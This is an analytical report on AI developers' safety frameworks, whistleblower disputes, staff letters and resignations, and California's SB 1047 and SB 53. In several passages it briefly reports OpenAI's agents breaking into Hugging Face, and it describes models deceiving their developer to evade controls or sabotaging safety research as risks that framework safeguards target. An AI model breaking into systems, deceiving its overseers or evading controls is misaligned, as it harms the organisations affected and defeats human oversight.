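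AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they report a serious concern internally. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who reports only internally may therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the regulator. California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers partly closes this gap by requiring anonymous channels and prohibiting retaliation. OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. One unnamed company responded to AIWI's publication campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

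### The dispute over non-disparagement agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He had refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the requirement and released former staff from it.

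Two months later Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reported that Anthropic had similar agreements with some former employees, who were also forbidden to reveal that the agreements existed. An Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the company had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance packages. He conceded that the clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said that the people who had signed them were free to disclose them and to raise safety concerns. He also said that some of the agreements had been unclear on this point. A critic of the company has since disputed that, citing former employees who remember an explicit ban.

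In the RSP, Anthropic now promises that no non-disparagement clause will prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or from disclosing the clause. This is a substantial improvement. An agreement that silences former staff makes a broken promise less likely to come to light, even if the company never enforces the agreement, because people who fear losing their savings will keep quiet.

### Letters from staff

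In June 2024, soon after the OpenAI revelations, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies, the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also noted that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Breaking a voluntary safety framework was usually not illegal at the time either.

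That September, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety frameworks. They argued that it was feasible and appropriate for these companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published similar voluntary frameworks. The signers were in effect asking the state to enforce practices that their employers advertised. Former OpenAI employees had made a similar point earlier in a public reply to the company. The governor vetoed the bill.

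"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published in July 2026, challenges employers much less. The signers wrote that companies face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Amodei signed the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

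The signers did not mention any company's framework, even though the letter followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), some outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Holding OpenAI to this pledge would have challenged the company directly. The signers instead argued that no company could slow down alone, repeating the argument Anthropic had used in February to explain why it had dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

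By one count, which used LinkedIn for company sizes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. This fits the idea that Anthropic's reputation attracts people who worry about AI, but signing is also easier when the chief executive has signed. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous in a first-day copy of the list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026).

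### Resignations at Anthropic

For years, most public resignations over safety embarrassed OpenAI. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a resignation letter describing how hard it was for him and the organization to let values govern actions.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more attention. Coxon had trained models at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

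Coxon said that the fear of extinction inside these companies was "not a marketing stunt". He gave up money to speak out, leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026), although he kept his OpenAI equity. Two researchers still at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who had defended responsible scaling policies in 2023, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority.

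Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he feared it would do so under pressure. He had limited opportunity to judge after four months on one team. He did not accuse the company of breaking the RSP. He objected to the strategy of joining the race to make it safer, which a company can pursue while following its framework perfectly.

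### Whether cautious staff slow AI down

Critics of Anthropic argue that its reputation for safety persuades cautious people to help build the technology they fear. Coxon's job gives this charge some support. He worked on pretraining, the initial and most compute-intensive stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Skilled people in that job make models more capable, whatever they think about the risks, so a safety framework that helped to recruit them would also have helped to speed up AI.

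Defenders reply that if worried people stayed away, developers would hire less worried ones, and progress would slow only a little while safety suffered a lot. The strength of this reply depends on the job. A researcher who designs safeguards, or who can delay a release, may change what the company does. A pretraining engineer mostly speeds up development, and their caution matters only if they use it to influence decisions. Even cautious senior people may be able to change little. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and replacing relaxed executives with worried ones would remove neither.

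There are some signs that staff influence company decisions. Public criticism, including from former employees, led OpenAI to end its restrictive exit agreements. Nolan attributes the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 partly to growing concern among employees, though the break-ins would have alarmed managers in any case. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public release.

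## The fight over California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to have safety frameworks. Developers that had publicized their frameworks had to tell legislators whether the state should require and enforce them. In September 2024, employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign the bill.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had outlined the idea in September 2023, the month Anthropic adopted its RSP. Developers would have had "to practice responsible scaling", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded and from which METR grew. Christiano endorsed the outline, saying that by requiring such policies, California could hold developers accountable "without meaningfully slowing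 down innovation". He therefore backed a mandate before the Bletchley debate, which supports his later claim that he did not see voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation.

### What the bill required

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

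The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), its term for a safety framework, before training such a model. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and the procedure for changing the protocol. It had to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to carry out the protocol as written, review it every year and publish a copy, redacted only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information.

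Many of the bill's requirements resembled what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. Mowshowitz described its demands as mostly "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That summary leaves out the most demanding rule, which required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if its own protocol allowed the release.

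The bill would also have required the developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would have protected staff from retaliation for telling the state their concerns about critical harm.

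If a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The maximum for a first violation was about $10 million for the cheapest covered model.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. This would have given some legal force to the "race to the top" that Anthropic hoped for, since a company with a weaker protocol than its rivals would have been easier to sue successfully. But if every developer had a weak protocol, each could have defended its own by comparing it with the others.

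A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance written by the state's Government Operations Agency, including binding rules for auditors and annual updates to the computing threshold.

### How the bill changed in August

The version in the Assembly in June gave the state more direct control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that a new Frontier Model Division would receive developers' protocols, review their annual certifications and accredit auditors. Courts could order a developer to delete a model if there was harm or an imminent threat. The committee still judged the requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement".

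Wiener amended the bill in mid-August, when it passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes:

- Wiener abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its three main tasks to the Government Operations Agency.
- He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and removed the penalty of perjury.
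- "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk became "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases.
- Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, where before they had only sent them to the state.

Most of these changes weakened the state's powers, but the last gave outsiders more information than the June version would have. The first compulsory audits also moved up from 2028 to 2026. Some coverage overstated the concessions. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but under the final text the state could still seek penalties for an imminent threat and a court order over any violation.

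### Anthropic's first letter

Several of the August changes followed requests in Anthropic's July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all its proposed changes. It also volunteered that regulation was needed because private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, which suggests it was not trying only to avoid a law.

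Anthropic cited its RSP as evidence that the bill's main idea was workable. It had applied the policy to two major product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for any company able to spend $100 million training a model. It noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, had similar policies, and that 16 companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish such policies. It therefore supported requiring frontier developers to have "some SSP-like plan".

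Anthropic then cited its experience with the same policy to argue that the state should not decide what went into such a plan. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the RSP, yet the first launch under it "uncovered many ambiguities". The company described such policies as "wet clay" and warned that premature rules could lock the industry into poor practices. It especially objected to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders for inadequate safety measures before any harm has occurred. It argued that state officials with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what worked.

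These positions are compatible, because a company can think every AI developer should have a safety framework without wanting the state to dictate the details. Later events also support Anthropic's warning about ambiguity, since by 2026 it had revised its RSP repeatedly and found its own thresholds much harder to apply than expected.

But Anthropic's experience shows less about the burden of a mandate than the company implied. Anthropic had found the RSP a reasonable burden when it wrote the policy, interpreted it and could amend it. Those launches could not show how burdensome the same policy would be with an auditor checking compliance and an attorney general able to sue. The RSP's ambiguities are also a reason for outside checks, because if Anthropic's own staff struggled to tell what the policy required, customers and legislators had little chance of knowing whether the company was complying.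 The bill addressed this by requiring developers to state their commitments objectively and in detail, while letting them revise the protocol if they published the changes. Anthropic asked legislators to lower their expectations for precise, reproducible testing procedures.

Anthropic proposed deterrence in place of pre-harm enforcement. Companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but they would choose what it contained. If shortcomings in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. This would have given a voluntary document legal weight and left decisions about safeguards to the people who knew most about the models.

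Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Damages for a catastrophe with mass casualties could far exceed a developer's assets, and a court can award them only after people have died. Rules that apply before any harm occurs are meant for such cases. Anthropic answered that nobody yet knew which rules would work and that catastrophes from AI were still hypothetical.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

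Anthropic made its requests before the August amendments. This is how they compare with the text legislators passed at the end of that month.

| Anthropic's request | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly. Civil penalties needed harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek a court order over any violation. |
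| Let a protocol's quality count in judging reasonable care | Yes. |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly. Another agency took over its main tasks, and the board remained. |
| Let the Government Operations Agency raise the computing threshold | Mostly. The agency could also lower it. |
| Have developers publish protocols instead of filing them with the state | Mostly. The attorney general also received copies and could demand the unredacted text. |
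| Remove a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Yes. |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Yes. |
| Ask for less precise testing procedures | Partly. Developers had to record specific tests before release instead of before training, but in enough detail for others to repeat them. |
| Make clear that outsiders could test a model before the developer had finished its own tests | Apparently. The duties that applied before release exempted reasonable evaluation. |
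| Replace deletion of model weights, as a remedy, with secure storage | Partly. The bill no longer named deletion as a remedy. |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the extra training cost $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever was greater | Partly. The bill used $10 million and a computing threshold. |
| Remove identity checks by cloud companies | No. |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of, or false statements about, the protocol | No, although contractors could rely on the developer's reporting process. |
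| Exclude authorized military and intelligence operations, and remove the catch-all category of harm | No, apart from an exemption where the rules conflicted with a federal contract. |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | No. |

The bill kept the board, the auditors and the state's power to go to court before a disaster. Anthropic had opposed most of these provisions, but it had not asked legislators to drop the audits.

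### Cautious support

On August 21 Amodei wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. He now described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was "not certain of this". He still worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general might use court orders too freely. Silicon Republic missed the shift and listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents the next day.

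In arguing for the bill, Amodei acknowledged how little the voluntary frameworks guaranteed. "Nothing prevents companies from making misleading statements about their SSPs," he wrote, or about their test results, and the public and lawmakers had no way to check whether a company was following its plan. He added that if the law required only transparency, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

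He overstated the legal point, because the FTC's ban on deceptive practices already applied to AI companies. But no law specifically required developers to describe their frameworks accurately, and California did not pass one until SB 53 in 2025. His comment about verification applied as much to Anthropic's own policy as to its rivals'.

SB 1047 would have done less than Amodei hoped to keep companies honest about their safety protocols. The final text prohibited false statements about a protocol only where they already violated another state law. A company that lied about its protocol but caused no harm or imminent threat would have risked a court order but no civil penalty under the bill. Anthropic had asked for a firmer provision on this point in July. The audits would probably have done more for honesty than the ban on false statements, because the auditor would have seen the full documents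 and the developer would have had to publish the auditor's report, with some redactions.

### Letters from OpenAI, Google and Meta

On the same day as Amodei's letter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that frontier AI raised questions of national security and competitiveness that belonged to the federal government. It also said that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and encourage engineers to leave California.

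Kwon argued that Washington was already acting, citing the voluntary commitments on safety testing that the White House had secured from leading developers in July 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI, and international agreements. He also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he described as including the voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and, as Kwon explained elsewhere in the letter, the White House had obtained the commitments before Biden issued the order.

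Kwon never mentioned the Preparedness Framework in his letter to Wiener, although OpenAI had published it eight months earlier and he discussed the protocols that the bill would require. He came closest when he wrote that the White House commitments "reinforced our existing practices". If OpenAI saw its framework mainly as a way to avert legislation, the letter was a natural occasion to tell Wiener that the company already did what he wanted. But Wiener could then have asked why OpenAI objected to a law requiring what it already did. Kwon's reasons for leaving the framework out are not known, and a letter about which level of government should regulate did not strictly need it.

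Google had written in June, a month after Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, argued that the bill would undercut innovation while doing little about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy*, an issue of Politico's California newsletter (Korte and Gardiner, 2024). Meta, which had left most of the public argument to trade groups, wrote later that month. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, said the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for events they could not prevent.

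Meta had a particular reason to worry about liability because it released the weights of its models for anyone to download and modify. Sherman accused legislators of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Anthropic also thought that best practices did not yet exist, but concluded that developers should have to write and publish their own in the meantime. Meta was not among the companies whose frameworks Anthropic had listed in July.

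A coalition of business groups used voluntary commitments against the bill more openly than any developer did. In its *Floor Alert*, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged legislators to support a national approach, and said this was why many of its members had signed the White House commitments. It also argued that the bill relied too heavily on computing power and cost, which made it both too broad and too narrow.

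### "What they've already committed to doing"

Wiener answered OpenAI the same day. He called SB 1047 a reasonable bill that asked large developers "to do what they've already committed to doing" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter but doubted that it would. He also said that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, since it applied to any developer doing business there. He said Kwon had not criticized "a single provision", which was nearly true. Kwon had objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board, but not to anything the bill required a protocol to contain.

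Six months earlier, Wiener had told Semafor why he distrusted voluntary protocols. He said that outsiders did not know exactly what companies were doing, that some companies took safety more seriously than others, and that there had been concern about inadequate protocols at one large corporation, which he declined to name.

Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, and William Saunders, who had been on its technical staff, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders on August 22. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) argued that developers, including OpenAI, had "largely agreed to" the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. The main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping these promises and hold them accountable if they did not.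 They wrote that OpenAI's opposition raised questions about how strong its commitments were.

They also alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures. Both men had resigned because they no longer trusted the company, so they were not neutral, but their allegation was specific enough that OpenAI could have rebutted it from its own records. They answered Kwon's call for federal action by arguing that Congress could preempt California's law if it ever passed one of its own. The bill provided that it would not apply where federal law preempted it.

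Supporters were right that developers had already promised the core of the bill, which was to test their most capable models for extreme risks, set out the safeguards they would use and publish their plans. But the bill also added a legal duty of care, yearly independent audits, rapid incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a state agency with power over the rules. Publishing a framework did not commit a company to accepting these additions. A company could sincerely intend to keep its promises and still fear lawsuits over honest mistakes or an official's misreading of an ambiguous test, so OpenAI's and Google's opposition to the bill did not prove bad faith.

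AI companies' opposition to SB 1047 still affects how far their safety frameworks can be taken as evidence of care. Audits and liability would cost a careless company far more than publishing a policy does, so supporting a law that imposes them is better evidence. By that measure Anthropic did better than OpenAI, though it accepted the bill only after State Senator Scott Wiener had narrowed the penalties.

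### The veto

Wiener's office announced that the Assembly had passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, and he argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI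 systems and their capabilities were developing.

Critics of the bill, including the Chamber of Commerce, had made the point about size before Newsom. It has some merit, since computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. Newsom's objection about settings is weaker, because the bill dealt with harms such as biological weapons, and a model that can help someone make one is dangerous even if most people use it for homework. Wiener complained that the governor had found the bill both too weak and too strong, and that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while the bill could still be amended.

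Newsom rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. The trade group NetChoice had called the harms "entirely theoretical" in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). Newsom disagreed with anyone who claimed there was no problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He also disagreed with those who thought the state had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, a view close to OpenAI's. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

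Newsom's veto message did not mention any company's safety framework or the White House commitments. If he had thought voluntary policies made the law unnecessary, he would probably have said so there, but he instead called for enforceable rules. This is fairly good evidence that the frameworks were not his main reason, though a veto message is a public justification and may omit considerations that influenced him privately. Newsom also praised the federal AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks. Both OpenAI and the Chamber had cited the institute, along with the voluntary commitments, as evidence that the federal government was already dealing with the issue.

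Other explanations for the veto require less guesswork. Korte and Gardiner reported that in May, before Google, Meta or OpenAI had sent its letter, Newsom warned at a San Francisco summit that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated AI. Members of California's delegation in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had urged him to veto the bill. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Concern about driving these companies away, or about losing their political support, could have led him to veto the bill even if no developer had ever published a framework.

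The RSP had a more visible influence on the bill's text. Nidumolu wrote in the Reuters report *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* that Wiener had revised the bill partly on Anthropic's advice, and Anthropic had drawn on its experience applying the RSP to argue for its proposed changes. The amended bill relied more on companies' own protocols and less on state supervision, but Newsom still vetoed it.

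## Lobbying since the SB 1047 veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed that California needed enforceable safety rules, so companies and legislators kept arguing about what those rules should contain. In that argument, a developer can offer its safety framework as a model for a law that would also bind its competitors, or it can offer the framework or some other commitment as a substitute for the law. Since the veto, Anthropic has mostly offered its framework as a model. OpenAI at first asked California to accept commitments other than its framework in place of state rules, and in 2026 it began asking for stricter rules.

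However, legislators can model a weak law on a framework. A company that wants legislators to copy its policy has little reason to want them to add an auditor or a large fine.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts to recommend an approach. When the group published a draft in March 2025, Anthropic replied that many of the recommendations matched what it already did, and gave its RSP as the first example. It also pointed out that the law did not require frontier developers to have a safety policy, "even one entirely of their choice", and that some had none. It wanted the state to fix this in a "light-touch way".

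Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure. It had no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care or ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office presented the bill as codifying commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, and said it created no new liability for harm caused by AI.

Trade groups opposed SB 53 anyway, and legislators narrowed it to answer their objections. The table compares the enacted law with the stronger version of summer 2025. It draws on two analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025) from July and another from September.

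| Provision | Summer 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Banned | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Loss of control that a developer must report | If it causes death, injury or damage to property | If it causes death or injury |
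| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the bill stricter. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the final amendments, when the audit requirement had already been removed. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and cited the RSP and similar policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It argued that without a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It also suggested later improvements, including more detail about tests and letting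 regulators update the rules, but did not propose audits.

The committee attributed the cuts to opponents and named Anthropic among the bill's supporters, so the timing does not show that Anthropic asked for the cuts. But the law Anthropic endorsed would require roughly what the company already did. By the costly-signal test, that is weaker evidence of care than support for audits would have been. The endorsement still helped the bill, because a frontier developer's support made it harder for trade groups to claim that the industry could not operate under it. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

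### OpenAI's request to count other commitments

In August 2025, while legislators were still amending SB 53, OpenAI sent Newsom a different proposal. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework" or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. His example of such a framework was the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it had also agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models for national security risks.

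Lehane reasonably argued that some tests need classified information that a state agency does not have, and that filing the same plan with several governments adds little safety. He also wanted the state to exempt smaller companies, which are less able to afford compliance.

But under his proposal a developer would have qualified by signing either kind of commitment, whether or not it then kept its promises. An agreement to let CAISI test models does not require a company to publish a safety framework or follow one. The EU code is closer to SB 53, but Wiener's office noted that companies disclose their plans privately to a government agency under the European rules, while SB 53 would make them public. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the Substack writer nomadsvagabonds called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the most convenient regulator.

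Lehane did not mention the Preparedness Framework, and neither had his colleague Jason Kwon in 2024. OpenAI would probably have kept publishing it under the proposal, but California could not have penalized the company for ignoring the framework or misdescribing its compliance.

Legislators accepted a small part of the idea. SB 53 lets the state recognize federal standards for incident reporting, but only if they are about as strict as its own or stricter. A developer that chooses to comply through a federal standard and then breaks it also violates SB 53.

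### What SB 53 makes enforceable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessments, and the risks of using models internally. The law does not specify the thresholds or which safeguards are adequate.

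SB 53 requires a company to review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore loosen a promise as long as it does so openly. When Anthropic published its compliance plan, it wrote that the law would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its own promise to pause even if other developers did not.

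The ban on false statements is the provision most relevant to safety branding. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The larger companies also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The text does not limit where a company makes a statement, so the ban should cover launch posts and letters to legislators as well as technical reports. In his 2024 letter to Newsom, Amodei had complained about misleading statements, and the ban mostly addresses that complaint.

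Penalties depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. They apply to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents, and failures to comply with the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for them. The multimillion-dollar fines described in press reports are possible only if the state proves several violations. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine alone would hardly deter a large developer. A public finding that it had misled people about safety could cost it much more.

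Violations are still hard to detect because, without audits, the state depends on employees, incident reports and the company's own risk summaries. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents, although California's general whistleblower law also protects others who report a violation.

Companies can also keep some alarming events to themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident did not count as a reportable loss of control because no injuries were reported. It would still have been reportable if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each part of that definition. The summer version of the bill included property damage, which would probably have made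 it easier to decide whether the incident was reportable.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It said that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires safeguards at this level against misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

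OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its internal experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

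The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

If OpenAI misread its own policy honestly and reasonably, the good-faith exception would protect its statement that it had complied, but not its failure to comply. To prove that failure, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the framework required the safeguards, and OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence. A developer that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to write its framework vaguely. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's requirement that a protocol be specific enough for outsiders to tell whether the developer is following it.

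If OpenAI's explanation materially changed the policy, the law also required the company to publish the revised framework and justify the change. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

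### A federal rule or a moratorium on state laws

In March 2025, OpenAI made its most direct case for voluntary cooperation as a substitute for state regulation. In proposals to the White House, it suggested that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

Republicans in Congress soon went further and added a provision to President Trump's policy bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed it in a New York Times essay that June. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that in ten years "all bets are off". He pointed out that Anthropic and other leading developers published their scaling policies although no law required them to. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted Congress to require this of all frontier developers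 instead of freezing state law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

Amodei used voluntary frameworks as a model for legislation, but he wanted state laws to focus narrowly on transparency and accepted that a federal standard could replace them. A month later, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed a disclosure rule for the largest developers that federal, state or international authorities could adopt. It warned that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months, as quoted by Axios (2025). In its response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic again cited its own framework and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind while arguing for a national standard.

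The argument about outdated tests is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it doesn't count against requiring an auditor to check whether a developer ran the tests it chose.

The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

### New York and Illinois

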